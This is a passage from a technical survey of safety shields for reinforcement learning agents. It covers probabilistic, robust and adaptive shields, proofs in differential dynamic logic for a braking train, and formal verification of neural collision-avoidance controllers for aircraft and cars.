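Heck and colleagues describe two shields that each keep one of the guarantees and weaken the other. They calculate the optimistic shield as if the agent would always act as safely as possible in the branches it didn't reach, and the pessimistic shield as if the agent would act as dangerously as possible there.

For each decision so far, the optimistic shield multiplies the extra risk of the chosen action, compared with the safest one, by the probability of reaching that decision. It allows an action as long as the sum of these products stays within the risk budget, which is the limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. In the chain of four decisions, the budget is 0.1. Taking B at the first decision uses all of it, so the shield blocks B at the second, which would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

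The pessimistic shield starts from the worst policy, which takes B every time and has a risk of 0.3439. To meet the limit of 0.1, the agent must first remove 0.2439 of that risk through safe choices. Taking A at the first three decisions removes 0.0729, 0.081 and 0.09, which add up to exactly 0.2439. The shield therefore permits B only at the last decision.

In the two-street example, the optimistic shield allows both fatal routes, so a reckless policy always crashes. This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices it has observed are compatible with some safe policy. The pessimistic shield blocks both routes, which keeps every policy within the limit but also blocks policies that would have been safe anyway.

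A shield is saturated if it is safe and allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. One saturated shield allows the fatal route only in the left street, and another allows it only in the right street. Neither is more permissive than the other, so the designer has to choose. Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield always exists, but the general proof gives no method for finding one.

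The program therefore builds the shield step by step, starting with the strictest one and going through a log of situations and the agent's choices in them. It permits another choice only if the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The order matters because permitting a useless risk first can use up the allowed risk that a useful one needs.

An online version needs no log. It blocks a risky choice when the agent first proposes it and, if the calculated risk is small enough, allows it from the next episode onwards. Updating the shield in the middle of an episode would be unsafe, because the shield would permit the fatal route in whichever street the drone had entered, left or right, and the drone would crash every time.

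### Tests with three kinds of agent

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models: a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone-delivery grids, and a power-management task in which a device must serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The largest model had about 87,000 states. They ran three agents on each model, a greedy one that ignored safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. Each model had three limits, which gave 36 combinations of model, agent and limit.

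In the power-management task, the greedy agent had a failure probability of 0.479 without a shield. The table gives its failure probability with each shield and, in brackets, the share of its choices that the shield allowed. The additive δ-shield is a variant that allows any action whose risk is at most a fixed amount above that of the safest action.

| Shield | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.2 |
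|---|---|---|---|
| No risk allowed | 0 (77%) | 0 (77%) | 0 (77%) |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.479 (100%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.479 (100%) |
| Online shield | 0.010 (79%) | 0.047 (84%) | 0.062 (87%) |
| Shield built from a log | 0.010 (79%) | 0.050 (85%) | 0.097 (91%) |

The additive δ-shield never intervened, although the agent failed almost half the time. This shield exceeded the risk limit in 12 of the 36 combinations, while the online shield stayed within it in all of them. The original δ-shield blocked every risky choice because each model had some policy with no risk. The pessimistic shield was also too cautious, and the optimistic one did no better than the additive δ-shield.

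A δ-shield can still do better than the online shield in a particular case. On the larger drone grid with a limit of 0.2, it reduced the greedy agent's crash probability from 0.912 to 0.139 and allowed 92 per cent of its choices, while the online shield allowed 73 per cent. But a δ-shield has no guarantee, so a designer can't know beforehand whether it will stay within the limit.

The online shield also gave the random agent little benefit on the smaller drone grid, where it allowed about as few choices as the shield that permits no risk. This is probably because the online shield permits choices for one exact history at a time, and a random agent rarely repeats a history. A version that uses only the current state needs less data, but it was much stricter in many of the tests. The online shield handled at least 700 decisions per second on every model, so speed is not the main obstacle. All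 these shields require the exact transition probabilities, which designers of real drones rarely have.

### Estimating unknown probabilities from samples

Suppose a designer counts 5 gusts in 100 test flights. The estimated chance of a gust is 5 per cent, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.6 to 11.3 per cent. With 50 gusts in 1,000 flights, the interval narrows to about 3.7 to 6.5 per cent. A shield computed for exactly 5 per cent could be unsafe in either case, because the true chance could be higher.

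Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute the shield from the intervals instead. Their program samples every action in every state many times in a simulator and calculates an interval for each transition probability. It makes the intervals wide enough that, with a chosen confidence (95 per cent in the tests), they all contain the true values at once. The shield then guards against the worst combination of probabilities within the intervals.

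It also tracks the remaining risk. The agent starts with a budget equal to the permitted probability of a violation. At each step it chooses an action and assigns a budget to each state that might follow. The shield checks that the expected value of these budgets, under the worst-case probabilities, does not exceed the present budget, and that no state gets less than the lowest risk achievable from it. In the chain of four decisions, an agent that takes B at the start has no budget left for later decisions, while one that takes A keeps its full budget of 0.1.

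Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy the shield allows is safe and that, if the shield uses exact risk values for the interval model, some allowed policy matches the reward of any safe policy. This is consistent with the theorem by Heck and colleagues because the agent here gives the shield information that the shields in the theorem don't receive. Before the gust, the agent has to divide its risk budget between the left and the right street, which commits it to how much risk it will take in each.

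The tests covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever the program could compute them. Shields based on simple estimates often missed that level when the number of samples was small or moderate, though their agents often earned high rewards. With more samples, the intervals narrowed, and agents with robust shields earned nearly as much as agents whose shields used the true probabilities.

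Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to verify a small failure probability, so the evidence for safety is mainly the proof. With very few samples, the intervals in one of the Pacman tasks were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Sampling also can't show that an unseen event is impossible, so the designer must know which transitions can occur, or at least the smallest probability any of them can have. The method needs a simulator or existing data because it tries every action in every state, including dangerous ones.

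### Keeping a backup policy ready

Another approach, used in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), is to train a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to make violations as unlikely as possible. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the risk of a violation if the agent takes that action and follows the backup policy from then on. If the risk is below the budget for the current step, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

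The step budgets must add up to no more than the total permitted risk. Goodall and Belardinelli proved that the shielded agent then stays within that total, whatever the task policy proposes, provided that the risk estimates are correct and the backup policy is safe enough at the start. Dividing the total equally is simple but cautious. In the chain of four decisions, each step would get 0.025, and the shield would never allow B. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest subtracting only the immediate risk of each action from what remains of the total.

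The strength of the guarantee depends on how the shield gets its risk estimates.

| Source of the estimates | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|
| Known transition probabilities | from the first step of training |
| Probabilities estimated from experience | with high probability, once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough |
| Risks learned directly, without a model | once learning has converged |

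Therefore, only the version with known probabilities can guarantee safe training from the start. Goodall and Belardinelli compared this version with ProbShield, an earlier method by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. ProbShield also requires known probabilities, and it divides risk among the possible next states.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: return | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: return |
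|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.978 | 0.93 |
| Grid with coloured bombs | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

Each method missed the requirement once, but within the reported margin of error. RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield on all four tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli say this is because ProbShield requires the agent to choose a risk budget for every possible next state, which makes learning harder. A shield may therefore give worse results even if it permits more policies in theory.

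Another version, for the Atari game Seaquest, learns a neural model of the game and estimates risk by simulating possible continuations in it. One of the rules required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The agent earned more reward than the other safety methods and rarely broke the rules, but the theoretical guarantee holds only if the learned model is accurate enough.

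### Judging several steps at once

A car that speeds up towards a green light does nothing unsafe at that moment, but it may be unable to stop when the light changes. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, therefore shield whole manoeuvres, called options, such as driving to the next intersection. Logical rules give the probability that each step is safe. The safety of an option is the product of its steps' probabilities, averaged over the ways the manoeuvre might unfold.

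A neural network learns to estimate this value from experience, without a model of the environment. After each step, training moves the estimate towards the safety of that step or, if the manoeuvre is unfinished, towards that safety multiplied by the estimated safety of the rest. The shield then multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each option by that option's estimated safety and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the policy is equally likely to choose two options with safety values of 0.9 and 0.1, the shielded agent chooses the first 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. The chance of an unsafe manoeuvre is still 18 per cent, because the shield makes dangerous options less likely but seldom excludes them.

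Ascari and colleagues proved that the safety value of an option is well defined, and that repeated calculation reaches it, if options last a limited number of steps. They did not prove a limit on violations. Their evidence for safety comes from LogiCity, a simulated city in which the agent had to reach a goal and avoid pedestrians near a school. One map imitated inertia by making the agent repeat its previous move 30 per cent of the time, whatever it chose. On that map, the agent committed 75 per cent fewer violations with the option shield than with a shield that looked one step ahead. When the network had learned its estimates beforehand, the reduction was 98 per cent.

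On a larger map, where the safe route required a long detour, the agent with the one-step shield broke few rules but never learned to reach the goal. The agent with the option shield learned to reach it, and almost never broke a rule when its estimates were learned beforehand. In all these tests, the designers supplied the four options, the rules were correct and the sensors made no errors. Learning the estimates beforehand also requires driving data collected before the shield is ready.

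## Taking a shield from a proof for a train that must stop in time

The shields described so far work on a finite list of states, such as whole litres in a tank or cells in a street. A train's position and speed change continuously, so no program can list all its states without rounding them. An engineer can instead describe the motion with equations, prove that a controller is safe for all positions and speeds, and use that controller as the shield.

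*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces this method with a train that has to stop before point e on the track. The train is at position x and moves at speed v. In each control cycle, the driver chooses to accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and up to T seconds pass before the next choice.

### A program that contains the physics

Such proofs use differential dynamic logic (dL), whose programs can contain differential equations as well as ordinary instructions. The train's program has two parts.

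- Ctrl: set the acceleration a to −B or, if enough track remains, to A.
- Plant: for at most T seconds, let x change at rate v and v change at rate a, without letting v fall below zero.

The safety claim is the formula

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe.

The semicolon means "and then", the star means "any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". Safe stands for x ≤ e. So if Init is true at the start, the train will not have passed the stopping point after any number of control cycles, whatever the driver chose in each. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, compares the brackets to "always" in temporal logic, except that a dL formula also contains the system it describes.

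Ctrl is a control envelope, the set of actions proved safe in each state. By design, a controller may choose any of them. A controller that always brakes stays within the envelope, and so does one that has learned to save energy or arrive on time.

### The invariant and the condition for accelerating

Nobody can check an unlimited number of cycles one by one, so the proof relies on a loop invariant. This is a statement that is true at the start, stays true after any cycle that begins with it true, and implies safety. If all three conditions hold, the train is safe after any number of cycles.

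The safety condition x ≤ e can't serve as the invariant. A train travelling at 20 m/s one metre before the stopping point satisfies it, but no controller can keep it true. The invariant has to ensure that the train can still stop:

x + v²/(2B) ≤ e.

The second term is the braking distance, since the train takes v/B seconds to stop and averages a speed of v/2 in that time. The left side is therefore the point where the train would stop if it braked now. This point stays fixed during braking, because x grows at rate v and the braking distance shrinks at the same rate, so braking preserves the invariant. A proof in dL can use such rates of change directly, even when the equations have no simple solution.

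Accelerating moves the resting place forward. In T seconds, the train covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT, from which it needs (v + AT)²/(2B) to stop. It may therefore accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

If the cycle ends early, the resting place has moved less far, so the condition covers that case too.

A train travelling at 20 m/s, with A = B = 1 m/s² and T = 1 s, covers 20.5 metres while accelerating and then needs 220.5 metres to stop from 21 m/s, so it needs 241 metres of clear track to accelerate safely. Braking immediately would take 200 metres. With between 200 and 241 metres left, the train has to brake. If the controller could act only every two seconds, accelerating would require 284 metres.

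The proof uses the letters A, B and T instead of these numbers, so it covers every train that fits the model. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. According to Platzer, its correctness depends on a core of fewer than 2,000 lines of code. KeYmaera X passes the remaining arithmetic to outside programs such as Mathematica. Users have to trust these programs unless they can obtain separate evidence for the result, which works only for problems of medium complexity.

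### From the proof to a monitor

ModelPlex, a tool within KeYmaera X, turns the proved controller into a formula that a computer can check while the train runs. Whenever the learned policy selects acceleration, this controller monitor checks the condition above using the current position and speed. At 20 m/s, the monitor allows the train to accelerate with 250 metres left but rejects acceleration with 230 metres left, so the train brakes instead. Braking is always available as the fallback because the envelope permits it in every state.

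An engineer can also use the formula to prove that the neural network itself is safe, as *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) does, and then run the network without a monitor.

All of this applies only to the model of the train. Platzer points out that renaming the file of a proof about a bouncing ball to "car" doesn't make any car safer. The proof doesn't hold for real balls either, because it assumes that they lose no energy when they bounce. ModelPlex therefore also produces a model monitor, which checks whether the latest observed movement fits the model's equations. If the controller commands braking at 1 m/s² for a second but the train slows from 20 m/s to only 19.2 m/s instead of 19 m/s, the monitor reports a mismatch.

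### Justified speculative control

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, built both monitors into a learning agent. At each step, the program checks the last movement against the model. If the movement fits, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor permits; otherwise it may choose any action. The method is called justified speculative control, on the reasoning that a proof about a wrong model no longer justifies restricting the agent. Fulton and Platzer proved that if the model is accurate, the agent stays safe throughout training, whichever learning algorithm it uses.

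They tested the method on adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another without hitting or losing it. The car could accelerate, brake or hold its speed relative to the car ahead. The agents used Q-learning with a table of action values instead of a network. In a second version, a disturbance had a 5 per cent chance of moving the cars two units closer. The results table shows outcomes from 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps.

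| Agent and environment | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored, accurate model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Unmonitored, accurate model | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Monitored, with disturbances | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Unmonitored, with disturbances | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitored agent followed steadily more than six times as often as the unmonitored one, but it still lost the car ahead from 96 per cent of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often than the unmonitored agent, but their own counts contradict this. The experiment supports the safety theorem but does not show that the agent learned to follow a car well.

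They also tried giving the agent a goal for situations outside the model. The program measured how far the last movement was from anything the equations allow, and rewarded the agent for getting back to behaviour the model describes. At disturbance levels of 5, 25 and 50 per cent, crashes fell from 3 to 2, 18 to 16 and 41 to 34, but differences this small could be due to chance.

Lifting every restriction after a mismatch is debatable. It can help because a wrong model may rule out the only way to avoid danger, such as accelerating a car to avoid being hit from behind. However, most mismatches are small, and a rule based on a slightly wrong model of the brakes would still correctly slow a train near its stopping point. A single faulty sensor reading could also remove all the agent's restrictions.

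*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes an agent that starts with several possible models and discards those whose predictions fail. The agent takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining models, so it stays safe if one of the original models is right. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) adapts proved monitors to agents that see only images.

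### Shields that become less strict as the agent learns

Often the designer knows the form of the equations but not all the numbers in them. A fixed shield must then allow for the worst possible values throughout. The adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues start out equally cautious but become less restrictive as measurements come in.

In one example, a train that receives the command u accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. Worn brakes might lower θ, and a tailwind might raise φ. The shield uses bounds on both numbers. Under the braking command u = −B, the guaranteed braking rate is the lowest possible θ times B, minus the highest possible φ. Suppose that B = 1 m/s², and that θ is initially known to be at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.1 m/s². The guaranteed braking rate is then 0.7 m/s², and stopping from 20 m/s may take up to 286 metres. If measurements raise the bound on θ to 0.95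 and lower the bound on φ to 0.02 m/s², this distance falls to 215 metres.

The designer must prove that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. This holds for the train because tighter bounds can only raise the guaranteed braking rate. Without this property, a new measurement could leave a moving train in a state where the shield permits no action.

#### Bounds from noisy measurements

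In a harder example, the slope of the track is unknown. The slope adds f(x) to the train's acceleration at position x. The designer knows that f never exceeds a limit F and changes by at most k per metre. A measurement at one place therefore also bounds f nearby, though the bound gets looser with distance.

The measurements contain random noise with a standard deviation of σ. From n measurements ωᵢ taken at positions xᵢ, the shield can calculate the bound

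f(x) ≤ average of (ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + zσ/√n.

The number z depends on how small a chance of error the shield accepts. For a chance of one in 100 million, z is about 5.6. In one of the tests, σ was 1 m/s² and F was 2.5 m/s². A single measurement then needs a margin of 5.6 m/s² for noise, which is too wide to improve the bound the shield already has. With 25 measurements, the margin is about 1.1 m/s², which can improve the bound. But older measurements come from further away, which makes the term with k larger. On an uneven track with a good sensor, a few recent measurements may give a better bound than many old ones.

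Each new bound may be wrong, so the shield has a safety budget, a limit on the total probability of error. Every statistical bound uses up part of this budget. Once none is left, the bounds stop improving, but the train can keep running safely with the bounds it has. Feng and colleagues proved that the probability of ever leaving the safe states is at most the budget, however long the train runs.

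A second learned policy, the inference policy, decides when to combine measurements and how much of the budget to use. It observes where measurements are available but not their values, because otherwise the agent could pick the most favourable ones. If each of 100 independent bounds has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 63 per cent, and the agent would tend to choose a wrong one. For a similar reason, the shield can't use a measurement again in a later control cycle. Within these limits, a poor inference policy can waste the budget but can't make the train unsafe.

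### Four simulated tasks

Feng and colleagues tested adaptive shields on four tasks. In the first, a train repeatedly climbs the same hill and has to stop within 100 metres of a station without overshooting it. In the second, the track changes in every episode. In the third, a robot with a lamp has to find a bridge and cross a river at night. In the fourth, an aircraft has to avoid an intruder that may or may not follow the rules of the collision avoidance system ACAS X.

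The safety budget was one in a thousand for the entire first task and one in ten million per episode for the others. The table gives averages over three training runs. The fixed shield used the same proof but never updated its bounds.

| Task | Return: no shield | Return: fixed shield | Return: adaptive shield | Crashes without a shield: training | Crashes without a shield: testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
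| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Train on varied tracks, uneven slope, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 | 0 |
| Train on varied tracks, smooth slope, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft and intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

Neither shield allowed a crash in training or testing. The agent always got more reward with the adaptive shield than with the fixed one, and on the river and aircraft tasks it did about as well with the adaptive shield as with no shield.

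The difference was greatest at the river. With a fixed shield, the robot's estimate of the bridge's position could never become certain enough for it to cross. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and walk along the bank until it found the bridge. Nobody had programmed this search. It helped because the shield would let the robot cross only after it had located the bridge.

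The aircraft could get evidence about the intruder from radio calls and from the intruder's flight path. Each source wrongly indicates that an intruder follows the rules once in 10,000 cases, which exceeds the limit of one in ten million. If the two sources err independently, both are wrong only once in 100 million cases. When both indicate that the intruder follows the rules, the aircraft could avoid it with a gentler manoeuvre.

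The statistical method matters as much as the proof. On the single hill, Feng and colleagues calculated the bounds with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value. With the looser Chebyshev inequality, the return fell from 7.0 to 5.4, no better than with the fixed shield. On the varied tracks, they compared the learned inference policy with fixed schedules. The schedule that combined measurements at every step had a return of 9.6 on uneven slopes but only 6.4 on smooth ones with a noisy sensor, while the learned policy had a return of 9.1 on both.

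They also varied the budget. On smooth tracks, a budget of one in ten per episode led to an average of 124 crashes during training, while budgets of one in 100,000 or less led to none. In the aircraft task, tightening the budget from one in ten to one in ten million lowered the return from 10.1 to 6.6. Three runs are too few to test a figure as small as one in ten million, so the evidence for it is again the proof. Designers also have to add up the budgets, because one in ten million per episode becomes one in a thousand over 10,000 training episodes.

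### What the proof gains and what it costs

A shield like the water tank's would be less precise for a train, because it would have to round position and speed. Methods that look ahead while the system is running usually guarantee nothing beyond the next few seconds. The dL proof covers continuous motion for an unlimited time, and the monitor only has to evaluate a short formula. Shielding took less than 15 per cent of the training time in the four tasks, and most of that was for the statistical calculations.

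This method requires expert work before training begins. Specifying the four shields produced 32 statements to prove, and KeYmaera X proved 27 of them automatically or with trivial help. Feng and colleagues say an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour, but acknowledge that this skill takes effort to acquire. Finding the right conditions may take longer. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) write in *CESAR* that most initial designs are wrong and need repair before a proof succeeds.

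Their program, CESAR, finds these conditions automatically. The engineer writes the train model but leaves blanks for the invariant and for the condition on accelerating. CESAR treats the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. If braking forever can't keep the train safe, no other series of choices can, so the program replaces the endless series of choices with continuous braking. Solving the equations for continuous braking gives the braking distance and hence the invariant. The program then calculates when accelerating for one cycle preserves the invariant.

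Other systems stay safe only by switching between actions. For these, CESAR considers a limited number of switches and may miss some safe states. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to liveness properties, so an engineer could also require the train to reach the platform.

The engineer still has to write the model when using such programs. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) formally verified five designs for a component that overrides a self-driving car's normal controller when necessary. The work exposed dangerous edge cases caused by small changes in the decision rules and showed which assumptions each design needed. One was that another part of the software correctly reports the point by which the car must slow down or stop.

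A shield taken from a correct proof can still fail if the proof's assumptions about the physics are wrong. Suppose the train from the earlier example has exactly 241 metres left and accelerates for a second, as the monitor permits. The rails are wet, and the brakes achieve 0.8 m/s² instead of 1. The train then passes the stopping point at about 9 m/s. The model monitor would detect the weak brakes soon after the train began to slow down, but by then the train could no longer stop in time.

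An adaptive shield could have allowed for weak brakes from the start if its initial bounds had included them. It doesn't need exact values, only correct assumptions about the form of the equations, the kind of sensor noise and how quickly the slope can change. In the four tasks, the simulators satisfied these assumptions by design.

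## Checking trained networks for aircraft collision avoidance against a proved rule

An engineer can check a trained network in advance, in every state that the proof covers, instead of monitoring it while it runs, as in the train example. This helps when a system has no obvious fallback. The standard test case is a network that tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

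### ACAS X and the networks that imitate it

Large airliners carry TCAS II, which uses fixed rules to tell the pilot when to climb or descend. Its planned successor, ACAS X, looks up the best advice in a large table of scores. Both are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) describes how the ACAS X score table was made. The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process (MDP) with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for each alert. A program calculated the expected score of every possible advisory at each point on a grid of situations. During a flight, ACAS X interpolates between the grid points and issues the advisory with the highest score. Advisories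 range from "do not climb" to "climb at 2,500 feet per minute or more", with "clear of conflict" issued if no action is necessary. Checking the table directly isn't feasible because it defines about 29 million regions and at least half a trillion cases.

No airline uses ACAS X yet. According to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026), the version for airliners is approved for European airspace, but a manufacturer expects it to enter service in the 2030s at the earliest. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) asked the Federal Aviation Administration to require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS.

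The table takes up a lot of memory, which is scarce in certified aircraft computers. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, cite earlier work in which a neural network needed about a thousandth of the space and performed as well in simulation. Parts of ACAS X are not public, so they built an open imitation, VerticalCAS. Its table covers 36 million situations, each described by the two aircraft's relative altitude and vertical speeds, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory.

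Julian and Kochenderfer trained nine networks to replace this table, one for each previous advisory. The networks take up 103 kilobytes instead of 1.22 gigabytes, although part of the saving comes from leaving out the other aircraft's vertical speed. They give the same advisory as the table 94.9 per cent of the time. The networks are research models, and the approved system uses a table.

The remaining 5 per cent of cases may be harmless or may lead to a collision. Simulations can't settle this because they cover only a finite number of encounters. Even a perfect copy of the table might be unsafe, since researchers had already found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe.

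### Checking every input in advance

Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer check such networks against a control envelope in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. A solver searches for a counterexample, a state where the envelope's invariant is true but the network picks an action the monitor would reject. For the train, this would be a state where it can still stop in time but has too little track left to accelerate first, such as 230 metres at 20 m/s, and the network accelerates anyway.

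If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the network always stays within the envelope, so the envelope's proof also applies to the network over an unlimited time horizon. The solver only has to check individual decisions, because the dL proof already covers the motion between them.

The networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units are at zero, the network is a linear function of its inputs. Standard verification programs rely on this, but they accept only linear conditions, and braking distance depends on the square of the speed. The tool by Teuber and colleagues therefore encloses each curve between straight lines, runs a standard verifier, and checks every suspected counterexample against the exact formula, so it neither misses counterexamples nor reports false ones. It also groups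 cases that share the same inputs, which reduced the number of queries for the aircraft networks from as many as 39 trillion to about 19,000.

### Two aircraft networks passed and six failed

Teuber and colleagues applied the tool to collision-avoidance networks with six layers of 45 units each. They took the envelope from an earlier proof about ACAS X and assumed that the other aircraft, the intruder, was in level flight. The table shows the result for each previous advisory, with speeds in feet per minute.

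| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Counterexample regions | Time to first counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none | – |
| Descend at 1,500 or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| Climb at 1,500 or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or more | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
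| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or more | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 or more | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 or more | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

The failed checks took longer because the tool went on to list every region with counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network's advice changes from a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute to a descent of at least the same rate. Six seconds later, the two aircraft are in a near collision that the pilot could have avoided.

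The two successful proofs do not show that the networks are safe in every case. They leave out the output "clear of conflict", so they would not detect a network that fails to warn the pilot when it should. They also apply only to intruders in level flight. In a partial check with climbing and descending intruders, Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for both of these networks too.

### Earlier proofs and their assumptions

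Julian and Kochenderfer had proved in 2019 that the VerticalCAS networks are safe, also for intruders in level flight. These networks are smaller, with five layers of 25 units. The proof uses a different method, which divides the possible inputs into 653,600 cells and uses a verification program to find every advisory that a network could give in each cell. Starting 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, it works out second by second which cells they could reach. The set of reachable cells contained no near collision and stopped changing 29 seconds after the loss of separation, so the result holds for all later times as well.

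The proof depends on how the pilot responds. Julian and Kochenderfer first assumed that the pilot accelerates immediately at a fixed rate, such as 12.2 ft/s² for an ordinary climb. When they allowed deviations of up to 5 ft/s² from that rate, the aircraft still passed at least 101 feet apart vertically, just above the limit. With deviations of up to 6 ft/s², the proof failed. The networks may still be safe in that case, because the method treats every advisory found in a cell as possible everywhere in that cell.

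The proof also failed when the pilot could take three seconds to respond. A pilot told to descend might still be following an earlier instruction to climb, pass above the intruder and then receive the opposite advice, and this cycle could repeat. Adding a rule that blocks a second reversal restored the proof. The ACAS X specification that Cleaveland and colleagues summarise assumes a delay of five seconds for most advisories.

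*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) replaces the fixed limits with probabilities. In its model, the pilot responds a second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20 per cent of the time. The intruder accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all, with equal probability. The paper proves that the probability of a near collision is below 6.05 per cent from any situation 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. If both aircraft start in level flight, the probability is below 4.73 per cent.

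These are upper limits for the worst starting situations under a pessimistic model, so they don't predict how often aircraft would nearly collide. They also depend on how much computing is done. In a simplified version with a fixed vertical speed for the intruder, the limit fell from 100 per cent to 2.68 per cent when the program divided critical cells into smaller ones. The full calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores, and Katz and colleagues expect more computing would lower its limit too.

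### A highway controller that failed the check

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied the envelope method to a car on a single-lane highway. Their envelope requires the controlled car to be able to stop without a collision even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can and the controlled car has only its weakest guaranteed braking force. They proved that the envelope is safe for an unlimited time, even if reaction time and braking force vary within given limits.

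The researchers first had to train a new network, because the actions of the agents supplied with the simulator did not match the written specification. "Brake" lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up to 15 m/s when told to brake. The new network could directly command the car to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The check took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 counterexample regions. Simulations based on these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. Braking in time would have prevented every crash in ordinary traffic.

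Prebet and colleagues then tested the network in 1,000 runs, starting from states where a crash was still avoidable. When the front car braked hard, the network crashed in 996 of them. With either a monitor or a shield derived from the envelope, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. The researchers had to relax the shield's check that the environment matches the model, because the simulator departed from the model so often that the shield would otherwise have been inactive in most states.

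The network had not learned to brake in time because cars in the simulator rarely brake hard. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller network in traffic with frequent emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the solver still found 11,059 counterexample regions. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the car in front braked.

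In 221 of the second network's simulations, a crash occurred even if the controlled car braked as hard as it could, which the proof rules out. The simulator caused these crashes by calculating the cars' motion in steps that were too coarse. With finer steps, they disappeared, while nearly all the crashes that the network had caused remained.

### Running the shield only where verification fails

A network that fails the check may still behave safely in most states. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) verify the policy region by region and save computing time by running the shield only where verification fails.

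They tested the idea on two navigation tasks: Particle World, a simple two-dimensional world with obstacles, and Mapless Navigation, in which a robot finds its way with local sensors. For each task, they trained more than 250 agents and selected the best five. None of the five Particle World agents collided in 100 random trials, but verification found unsafe inputs for all of them. A shield prevented collisions and changed at most 11 per cent of the actions, but it made each agent at least 31 times slower.

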